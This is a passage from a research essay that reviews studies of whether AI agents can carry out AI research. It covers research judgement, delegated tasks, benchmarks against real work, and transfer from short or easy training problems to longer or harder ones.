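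The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They gave the agents far less time than the original authors had, but the agents left money unspent, so another week probably would not have changed much.

Fable 5 could not be tested because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also partly explain its poor result on InnovationEval.

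### Judging without an answer key

METR's November update includes tasks that depend more directly on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but have weaker judgement when they lack clear, fast feedback. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

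Models are improving at designing tests. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs were really useful, so the bar is presumably lower than that. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Designing a useful test takes ideas, judgement and a fair amount of work, so a failure could come from any of these. In June, METR (2026) found a more specific weakness when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

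Comparing finished proposals removes most of the other difficulties, because the solver doesn't have to invent or carry out anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were strongly confident, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

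With only 92 pairs, sampling error alone puts Fable 5's score between about 50% and 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The scores also measure only agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would have produced good research. Still, the task is short and needs no new idea, so neither length nor a lack of insight explains the result very well.

Earlier, the chance of finding an idea and then completing the routine work was q × p^n. That formula assumes the solver recognises a good idea when it has one. Without that assumption, the chance of success becomes

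q × j × p^n

where j is the chance that the solver chooses the good idea and keeps working on it.

Suppose an agent has eight possible directions, only one of them good, and compares them in pairs until one is left. The good direction has to win three comparisons. If the agent judges each pair correctly 60% of the time, the probability j that it chooses the good direction is 0.6³, or 22%. With 77% accuracy, j is 46%, and with guessing it is 12.5%. An agent that is 90% likely to have the good direction on its list, and 90% likely to carry it out correctly, would still succeed only 17.5% of the time if its judgement were 60% accurate. If a quick and reliable test existed, the agent could try all eight.

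Poor judgement may partly be a failure to collect evidence. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to learn a judge model's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. The agents did better when more scores were available, but by default they didn't use them all. Fable 5 led with small allowances but failed to improve with the largest. An agent that stops requesting scores too soon will appear to have poor judgement, even if it could have learned the judge's preferences. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which left most of their money unspent, may have had the same problem.

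### What researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their ordinary work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October.

OpenAI cautions that the figures depend on which tasks its staff choose to delegate. The increase understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop delegating those tasks.

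The kind of task seems to matter more than the seven months of progress between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The gap between the 79% and 25% success rates is 54 percentage points, compared with a rise of 23 points over the seven months. Checking a training run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble, so it is probably closer to routine work, but the coding tasks may also be longer, which could explain some of the gap.

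Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much real work AI can do. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the task length that models can handle are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The greater difficulty of real work may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmark figures in this comparison are extrapolated from a general index of capability, and an employee may step in on a task that an agent would eventually have finished.

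Naam also says that OpenAI's internal task lengths are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks can't settle this, because the growth estimate depends on how success is assumed to fall with task length. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% makes the 50% time horizon 1.9 times as long. Under METR's curve with a slope of 1, the same rise makes it 2.9 times as long, close to the 3.1 times that METR's 131-day doubling time would give over seven months.

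People usually set the direction of this work. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar arrangement at AI companies generally, though in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. Delegation figures are therefore better evidence about execution than about choosing what to study.

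Epoch AI's staff tested AI models on a wider mix of their own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. An average over such different tasks doesn't show how well the models plan, but it suggests that human standards are still hard for them to meet, even on familiar work.

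### Do known criteria make a problem easier?

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl calls a problem "benchmarkable" if someone can specify exactly what would count as a solution and check it automatically. He argues that such problems tend to be easier, because people who already know precisely what a solution must look like probably know most of what they need to find it. With harder problems, people often can't say what would count as a solution until they have made much of the discovery.

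Scholl adds that developers can train a model on a problem whose criteria they know. Benchmarks would then overstate AI systems' general ability, because they test the kinds of work that training improves most.

AI systems have since proved famous conjectures whose success criteria mathematicians had known for decades. Knowing the criteria did not make the leaps small, at least for the specialists who had spent years on the problems. The proofs show that a problem can be benchmarkable and still need an idea that experts failed to find. They don't refute Scholl's general claim, because he had already conceded that some famous open problems were exceptions.

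He also wrote, in a footnote, that an AI solution would impress him more if researchers had no way to measure progress towards it, and most if they didn't know what would count as a solution. His example of the last kind is open problems in physics. For most of the famous conjectures, researchers knew what would count as a solution but had no way to measure progress towards it.

The InnovationEval results are harder for Scholl to explain, because Epoch AI specified both the goal and the measure of progress and the models still did badly. General weakness is a poor explanation, since one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture and the other, Fable 5, had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. However, nobody knows how many other conjectures they tried and failed to settle. How much effort it takes to check an attempt, and how reliable the check is, may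 matter more than whether the criterion is known.

| Task | Known criterion? | How an agent can check an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | Yes | Proof checker or calculation | AI settled several |
| Training a small language model as fast as possible | Yes | Short training runs | Agents beat the human baseline |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Slow, noisy training runs | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
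| Kirgis and colleagues' two questions | No | AI reviews of uncertain quality | Reviewers rejected both papers |
| Choosing between proposals in TASTE | No | None | 60% agreement, compared with 77% for researchers |

The result for training a small model comes from earlier work that Kirgis and colleagues cite. On that task, an agent can try a change, see whether training got faster, and move on. An agent can run 1,440 trials in a day if each takes a minute, but only two if each takes ten hours, so it has to choose the longer ones well.

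The pattern also fits Scholl's point about training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. A quick check could therefore help during training, by teaching a model which approaches work, or during the task, by letting the model discard bad guesses.

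Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model which of two approaches to proving a theorem will work before it tries either. If it usually chooses correctly, training has taught it to judge approaches without checking them. If it does no better than chance but still proves the theorem when it can test both, it depends on checking.

A similar experiment could show how much judgement matters in Kirgis and colleagues' study. After ten hours, an original author could tell the agent only which of its own hypotheses to keep. The agent would get no new ideas and would still have to do all the work. If its paper improved greatly, the agent had been choosing badly. If not, it probably lacked a later idea or couldn't design a convincing experiment. A second group of agents should be told to keep a hypothesis picked at random, because being told to persist might help whichever hypothesis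 they keep.

For now, poor judgement explains the agents' early decisions in that study better than the length of the task or a lack of initial ideas does. A lack of insight also contributed to the agents' problems, because they failed to find new approaches when their first ones ran into trouble.

These results may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues' main runs used Opus 4.8, and InnovationEval's blind test used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which now have successors. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026).

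## Training on short tasks and testing on longer ones

A child who has learned to add 10-digit numbers on paper can add 20-digit numbers without another lesson, because every column works the same way. Neural networks often lack this ability, which researchers call *length generalization*. It is the simplest kind of transfer from short tasks to long ones, because the longer problems need no new kinds of step.

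If developers train AI agents mostly on short tasks, as Chan suspects, the agents' performance on long tasks may depend on how well that training carries over.

### From ten digits to twenty

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, may fail to add 20-digit numbers after being trained to add numbers of up to ten digits, even if it has learned the right rule for each column.

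The network needs the 15th digit of each number to write the 15th digit of the answer. No number in training had a 15th digit, so the network may have learned to pair digits in a way that works only for the first ten.

The network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. In 4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,555, every column adds up to nine, and the answer is 9,999,999,999. If the last 5 becomes a 6, a carry runs through every column and the answer is 10,000,000,000. A person works from the right and handles the carries one at a time, but a language model normally writes from the left, so it has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. Enough computation for 10 columns may not be enough for 20. Researchers often avoid this problem by writing the numbers backwards, so that the model can handle one column and one carry at a time.

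Small errors also accumulate, but they explain only a mild decline. A model that gets 99% of ten-digit sums right is about 99.9% accurate on each digit. At that rate, it would still get 98% of 20-digit sums right.

The actual results were usually much worse. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) cites papers from 2019 to 2022 in which networks struggled with inputs longer than those in training. Standard transformers had trouble even copying longer strings of characters. Later researchers got better results by changing how the network represents positions, or by labelling digits so that matching ones were easy to find, but many of these fixes suited only one kind of task. The basic weakness remains. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers scored close to chance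 on sequences twice as long as those in training, with or without written reasoning.

### Models that learn from their own answers

Lee and colleagues left the transformer's design alone and changed the training. Their method relies on the fact that a model trained on ten-digit sums can often do 11-digit ones, even if it can't do 20. For ordinary addition, it works like this:

1. Train a small model on 2 million correctly solved sums of up to ten digits.
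2. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, and have the model answer them.
3. Discard answers that look wrong, and treat the rest as correct.
4. Train the model further on the old and new sums together, taking half of the examples from the newest batch. Then return to step 2 with sums one digit longer.

After 60 rounds, the model could add numbers of up to about 75 digits, although nobody had given it correct answers for numbers longer than ten digits. The table shows how far the method went on other tasks.

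| Task | Longest problems with correct answers supplied | Length reached | How the researchers filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with the digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | No filter |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | 120 characters | No filter |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 75 digits | By length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | By length and voting |
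| Finding the shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | By voting |

Both filters work without access to the right answer. The length filter discards answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the batch, because models tend to leave out digits or whole steps on problems of unfamiliar length. For voting, the researchers trained several models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if most of them agreed. On multiplications of five digits by six, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four of five models agreed, their shared answer was right 93.3% of the time. Voting works here, as it does for MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

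Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers in one batch make the model less accurate on the next, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". If 0.1% of the first batch is wrong and the share of wrong answers grows by a fifth each round, it reaches 24% after 30 rounds. With a filter that catches half of the wrong answers, the share would instead fall by 40% each round.

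The researchers also deliberately put errors into the training data. Realistic errors, such as a dropped digit or a digit off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors in later rounds than in earlier ones. It kept giving the same wrong answers to the sums it had learned incorrectly, but it could still learn to add longer numbers.

As training went on, the model also became able to solve problems further beyond the lengths it had trained on. By adding several lengths at a time, the researchers reached ten-by-ten multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they decided how many lengths to add by checking the model against correct answers, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

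Lee and colleagues describe some of these results as easy-to-hard generalization. But a 30-move path through a maze takes the same kind of moves as a nine-move path, only more of them, so I would count it as short-to-long transfer. The loop also works only if the models can already solve some problems slightly longer than those they trained on. When the models had to multiply without writing out the steps, they did too poorly on slightly longer problems for the loop to start.

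### Borrowing length from a related task

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on longer examples of other tasks. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on reversed addition of up to 16 digits. This training alone did not carry over to longer sums. They then trained the same kind of network on addition together with two simpler tasks that went up to 32 digits.

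In one of the simpler tasks, the model adds each column and ignores the carries. In the other, it only marks where carries occur. For 47 + 85, the first answer is 22, because 7 + 5 ends in 2 and so does 4 + 8. The second answer marks a carry in both columns. The two answers together are enough to work out the true sum, 132.

With this extra practice, the best networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, though their training included no sums longer than 16 digits. Subtraction also worked as a companion task. A network trained to copy the first of two 32-digit numbers got no better at adding them, so practice with long inputs was not enough. The skill that carries over to addition may be matching up the digits of two numbers, which copying doesn't require.

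Cai and colleagues looked for signs of this sharing inside the networks by disabling, one at a time, the attention heads that let a transformer draw on other parts of its input. When the ability to handle longer problems carried over well from one task to the other, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads.

Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits fluctuated during training. The effect was strongest when neither task's training length was more than twice the other's. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. Lee's loop keeps raising the length limit, whereas a companion task raises it only to about the length the companion was trained on.

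Pretraining on ordinary text seems to provide some of the same benefit. Cai and colleagues taught reversed addition to versions of a small language model saved at different points in its pretraining. The later versions did better on longer sums. A large language model may therefore start with more ability to handle long tasks than the results from these small networks suggest.

### Chains of school problems

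In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) moved from single sums to word problems. They joined short problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, into long ones in which each answer supplies a number for the next question. In their example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, which is $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl who has half the money gets $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. That five becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week. The final question is how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 1,040.

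They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model practised single problems first, then chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 problems. The table compares this model with one trained only on single problems, using the same amount of computing. The last column shows how the model trained on growing chains would score if it found each problem in a chain as easy as a single problem.

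| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on growing chains | Prediction from single problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 35% | 37% | 59% | 74% |
| 3 | 20% | 21% | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% | 19% | 55% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.3% | 4% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems and hardly any better at chains. Training on chains more than doubled its success rate on chains of four or five problems. The model also solved a few chains longer than any in training, but only 2% of those with eight problems.

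Motwani and colleagues explain the gap between the last two columns by splitting success at each link into two parts. One is p, the chance of solving a single problem. The other is σ, the chance of keeping track of everything needed at that point in the chain. The chance of being right after j links is then

s(j) = p × σ(j) × s(j − 1)

Before training, the model solved about half as many chains of two as p alone would predict. After training, it solved about four-fifths as many as predicted, so σ for the second link rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

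Some of the original gap may come from changes to the numbers in the questions. When the researchers put an earlier answer into a question, they changed its numbers and recalculated the answer. The new numbers could be less convenient than the original ones, which would make even a single problem harder. To measure the effect of chaining alone, they would need to test the altered questions one at a time.

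The order of training mattered too. Training only on chains of five, or on all five lengths mixed together, did not improve the model's results on chains of three or more. The model makes 16 attempts at each chain, and training makes the attempts that did better than the rest more likely. If all 16 fail, none did better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20% per attempt, 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. That share falls to 44% at a success rate of 3.6%, and to under 2% at 0.1%.

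Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training uses only the longest chains, but roughly in proportion to length if training lengthens the chains gradually. The proof assumes that every length needs its own skill, which practice on shorter chains cannot improve. The proof can explain why gradual training is efficient, but not why a model would improve at keeping track over lengths it has never practised.

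### New ideas or fewer slips?

The model trained on chains also did better on competition mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, its average score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half of the 30 problems to about three. A model trained on single problems scored 6.9%, but that figure seems to come from a shorter training run, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

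Motwani and colleagues say that the model learned new abilities. Their main evidence is that the original model, even with 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight problems, solved far fewer chains than the model trained on progressively longer chains. They argue that the original model should have caught up if training had only made existing successes more frequent.

Fewer errors on individual links could produce the same result. Suppose a model gets each of eight links right 40% of the time. It completes the chain once in about 1,500 attempts, so 128 attempts give it an 8% chance of at least one success. If training raises its accuracy on each link to 60%, that chance rises to 89%. The model would appear to have gained a new ability, although it could already do each link some of the time.

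The AIME problems that the model newly solved also suggest that it makes fewer slips. The researchers drew the calculation for each problem as a graph, in which height is the number of operations that must be done in sequence and width is roughly how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. The newly solved problems had an average height of 10.3 and an average width of 4.7, compared with 6.75 and 8 for those the original model could solve. So the model had improved on longer and narrower calculations, as it should after practice on chains. These averages cover only a few problems, and a graph drawn from a finished solution can't show how hard the solution was to think of.

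Results on other tests were mixed, with success rising from 23% to 47% on logic puzzles but falling from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry. I think the gains mostly come from more reliable execution, including better tracking of intermediate results. One could test this directly by giving the original model a short sketch of the solution to each newly solved AIME problem, as Hasan and colleagues did with olympiad problems. If the original model then succeeded, training had probably helped the trained model find the approach, but if it still failed, it had lacked the ability to carry out the solution.

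### Agents on longer jobs

Agents add another difficulty, because their surroundings change as they work. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on jobs of four steps, with actions such as sorting a table and then filtering the result. At each step, the agent sees every table made so far and chooses between two actions, only one of which is right. Other software does the sorting and filtering.

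The agent completed all 20 test jobs that required four actions, five of the 20 that required eight, and none of the 20 that required 16. A model of this size can learn to complete 16-action jobs, since one trained on them completed 17 of 20.

Accumulated errors were only part of the cause. The researchers also put the agent into correct intermediate states and asked only for the next action. Past the fourth action of the 16-action jobs, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about as well as tossing a coin. When they then hid the contents of every table except the one needed next, the same agent completed 18 of 20 jobs with no further training.

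Hiding the other tables also reveals which one matters, so part of the improvement comes from that hint. To check this, the researchers named the relevant table but left all of them visible, and the agent completed seven of 20 jobs. With the same hint and the other tables hidden, it completed 19. Prompt length was not the main problem either. In eight-action jobs, adding irrelevant tables more than quadrupled the length of the prompt but reduced successes only from eight to seven. The agent seems to have learned to choose actions in scenes with a few tables, and 16-action jobs soon had more than that.

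In a separate study on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, Nie and colleagues trained a much larger model only on short tasks. It completed 26 of 30 runs on new short tasks and 5 of 30 on long ones. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

If models struggle with longer tasks because what they see is unfamiliar, software can try to keep it familiar. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested this in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it sees. In their preferred design, a long document stays in a file. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. A longer document produces more pieces, but each copy still sees only a short piece.

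They trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, scores on the long versions followed the training scores closely. Without the harness, the model improved on short versions but much less on long ones. Most of the extra length came from more text to read rather than more actions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that people often confuse the amount of text with the number of actions, even though they can vary independently. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise treats handling more segments of the same length as much easier than handling longer segments.

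One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments did lengthen the work itself. They took 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and gave it four in a row, each unlocking the next. If the tasks did not affect one another, the model should have completed all four about 90% of the time with one try at each. It had two tries at each but completed all four only 55% of the time. Advising it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47%, while further training to do so raised it to 78%.

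### Recovery and the limits of these tests

An agent trained on short jobs also has to recover from more mistakes when the jobs get longer. Nie and colleagues tested recovery by making the same invalid request on the agent's behalf after four correct actions. A larger model, trained with all the tables visible, then completed all 50 of its jobs. When the same model was trained with most tables hidden and tested with all of them visible, it completed none and kept making invalid requests until it ran out of turns. But an invalid request changed nothing in these jobs, so the agent only had to choose the right action on its next turn to recover, which is much easier than repairing a damaged file.

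Training on longer examples doesn't always improve an agent's ability to recover from errors. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained agents to imitate recorded work at a computer's command line and varied how much of each recording they used. Agents trained on short stretches stopped too soon, those trained on medium ones recovered well from errors, and those trained on the longest persisted too long. Agents trained on 12,000 tokens of each recording solved 29 tasks on average, compared with 26 for those trained on 16,000. The best length also depends on the type of task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), allowing more turns during training helped on tasks that involve several apps but made training unstable on a test of calling software functions.

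Training on short tasks has transferred best to longer ones when each step follows the same rule at every length and the model can always find the information it needs. Experimenters can ensure both conditions when they build the tasks themselves. Real projects may not meet the first condition, because a month of work can include kinds of decisions that never come up in an afternoon. *KLong* (2026) describes the more direct approach of training agents on extremely long tasks that include long-running experiments.

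None of these experiments tests whether practice on longer tasks helps a model find a missing idea. Researchers could test this by replacing the last problem in each of Motwani and colleagues' chains with one that needs an insight, then comparing a model trained on single problems with one trained on progressively longer chains. They would also give both models the last problem alone, with the correct numbers from the earlier problems filled in. If the model trained on chains does better only on the full chain, it has learned to carry results forward. If it also does better on the last problem alone, practice with routine chains has helped it find ideas.

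## Training on easy problems and testing on harder ones

People who train AI systems can usually label easy problems correctly, but often can't label hard ones correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that even people who have or are studying for a doctorate can get 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong. If training on easy problems also makes a model better at hard ones, supervisors can train it on work they can mark and still get good results on work they can't. This is called easy-to-hard transfer, and how much a supervisor needs it depends on why the work is hard.

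### What a supervisor can check

In a long routine task, a person can check any step but not all of them. Suppose a model adds up a ledger of 2,000 entries and a supervisor checks 100 of them at random. If 20 entries are wrong, the supervisor has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5%, and that mistake still makes the total wrong. Spot checks can therefore estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but they can't guarantee that a particular result is correct. This is not a serious problem for training, because every label the supervisor provides is reliable and more people can provide more labels.

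In a task that needs insight, a person may be able to check an answer they could never have found, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A supervisor can reward a model for such an answer without knowing how to reach it, but can't demonstrate the solution. If every attempt fails, the supervisor has no correct answer to reward and may not be able to tell which attempts came closer.

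Some work, such as choosing a research direction, is hard both to do and to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a model for it. Supervisors can break the work into parts that they can judge, or they can train the model on easier tasks and trust the result to carry over. But to find out whether the training carried over, they would have to evaluate the model on the hard task, which they can't do. They would need either a better way to evaluate the hard task or a theory good enough to predict the transfer without testing it.

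### School questions and college questions

Hase and colleagues measured easy-to-hard transfer on questions with known answers. They gave a language model a few easy examples with correct answers, tested it on hard questions, and compared it with the same model given hard examples or none. The share of the benefit that easy examples recover is

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

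If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the benefit.

The researchers used seven measures of hardness. Six were based on how people see a question: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the correct answer. The table gives the main results for Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, with eight or ten examples in its prompt.

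| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | Share recovered | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| School science, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 98% | ±36 |
| School science, by kind of thinking | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 100% | ±20 |
| Science and mathematics, by level | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
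| General knowledge, by facts to combine | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% | ±93 |
| School word problems, by steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% | ±60 |

The two lowest figures are for the number of steps or facts, the measure closest to length, but the margins are too wide to conclude that length transfers worse than the other measures. None of the seven measures records whether a question needs an idea that the solver doesn't have, so these results provide little evidence about insight.

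Accuracy generally fell as hardness rose on each measure, but the correlations between the measures were fairly low. A question can be hard because it belongs to a later school year, has many steps, or is long, and a question that is hard in one of these ways is often not hard in the others.

Easy examples probably worked so well because the model already had most of the ability it needed. Across all the word problems, Llama-2-70b scored 5% with no examples and 56% with eight worked ones. Eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge from the model's earlier training, and they do not claim to have taught it new skills. They also tried trivially simple questions in the same format as the test. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was not just learning how to lay out an answer.

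Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of training on college examples, and training on third-grade examples gave 57%. But easy examples have a practical advantage because people label them more accurately. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy ones gave better results on the hard test.

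### Difficulty as models experience it

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's data. They did not use people's opinions of difficulty.

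They sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group of questions improved on the next-easiest groups but did badly on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was wide, the trained model sometimes scored below the untrained one. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either, and on one set of reasoning tasks it made the model worse at them.

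Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from those of Hase and colleagues. First, people's ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for models, so a "hard" group chosen by people contains many questions that are easy for a model. Second, dividing questions into ten groups allows much wider gaps in difficulty than dividing them into two or three. Third, Kordi and colleagues tested a wider range of skills.

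The two studies also measured different things. Hase and colleagues started with a model that had little practice at answering questions, so examples of any kind could draw out a lot of ability. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain. They also didn't compare training on easy questions with training on questions as hard as the test, because they would have been testing the model on questions it had trained on. Easy examples can therefore recover most of the benefit of hard ones even where neither adds much to an instruction-trained model. Faulty questions may also have contributed. If the answer key is wrong, nearly every model is marked wrong on the question, so it ends up in the hardest group, and training on it reinforces a wrong answer.

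For school word problems, the number of steps in a solution correlated fairly well with difficulty for models (0.49), but for competition mathematics it correlated hardly at all (−0.08). A plausible reason is that the steps in word problems are mostly routine, so each adds about the same risk of error, whereas a short competition solution may depend on a trick.

For supervision, it may be enough if the ability to score answers transfers from easy problems to harder ones. Kordi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhiqing Sun and others in which models trained to solve easy problems did not necessarily improve on harder ones, but models trained to score solutions could. This makes sense for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Training on a mixture of difficulties also seems safer than training on either extreme. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a study of models that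 learn from a stronger teacher, those trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

### Bigger problems, combined skills and new methods

Difficulty scores don't show why a question is hard. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematics problems so that they would know why each one was hard. Their benchmark generates the problems with 40 programs, each designed around one method. Its three kinds of test are based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's types of creativity.

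*Exploratory* tests use the same method on a bigger problem. For example, a model might practise counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then have to count them in a 12-sided polygon.

*Compositional* tests combine two methods that the model practised separately. In one test, the model first practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. It must then find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

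*Transformative* tests look like the practice problems but are meant to need a different method. In one, the model practises finding the rank of a matrix by eliminating entries one at a time. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. The test asks for the rank of an n×n matrix with ones and zeros in a chessboard pattern. Such a matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2 for any n above 1, and the model can find it without elimination.

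Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy.

| Test | Practice | Change on practised problems | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Small logic grids | +61 points | +53 points on larger grids |
| Exploratory | Simple geometry | +31 points | +8 points on more complex geometry |
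| Compositional | Rotated polygons and letter patterns | +70 and +16 points | From 5% to 20% on counting rectangles |
| Compositional | Whole-number divisors and polynomial roots | Large gains on most practised skills | No gain on polynomial divisors |
| Transformative | Ranks of ordinary matrices | +56 points | From 70% to 40% on patterned matrices |
| Transformative | Most other methods | Gains | Near zero before and after |

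The exploratory tests are the closest to longer tasks, since bigger problems mostly need more steps of a familiar kind. Training helped on these tests, but less as the problems grew. With greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, and after training on the four easiest, accuracy on the fifth was still only 3%. The transformative tests are the closest to tasks that need insight. The only notable gain on them was 10 points, and the model got it by using the old method on variants simple enough for that method to work.

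The drop on patterned matrices is the most informative result. Practice made the model much better at elimination but apparently less likely to detect when elimination was unnecessary. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model learns the intended strategy in training but falls back on a brittle one when problems become harder and less familiar.

The compositional tests fall in between. The model already has both methods, but combining them may take insight. *OMEGA* uses counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon as an exploratory example for a model trained on octagons, and as a compositional example for a model trained on rotated polygons and letter patterns. So whether a problem is a larger version of a familiar one or a new kind of problem depends on what the solver has done before.

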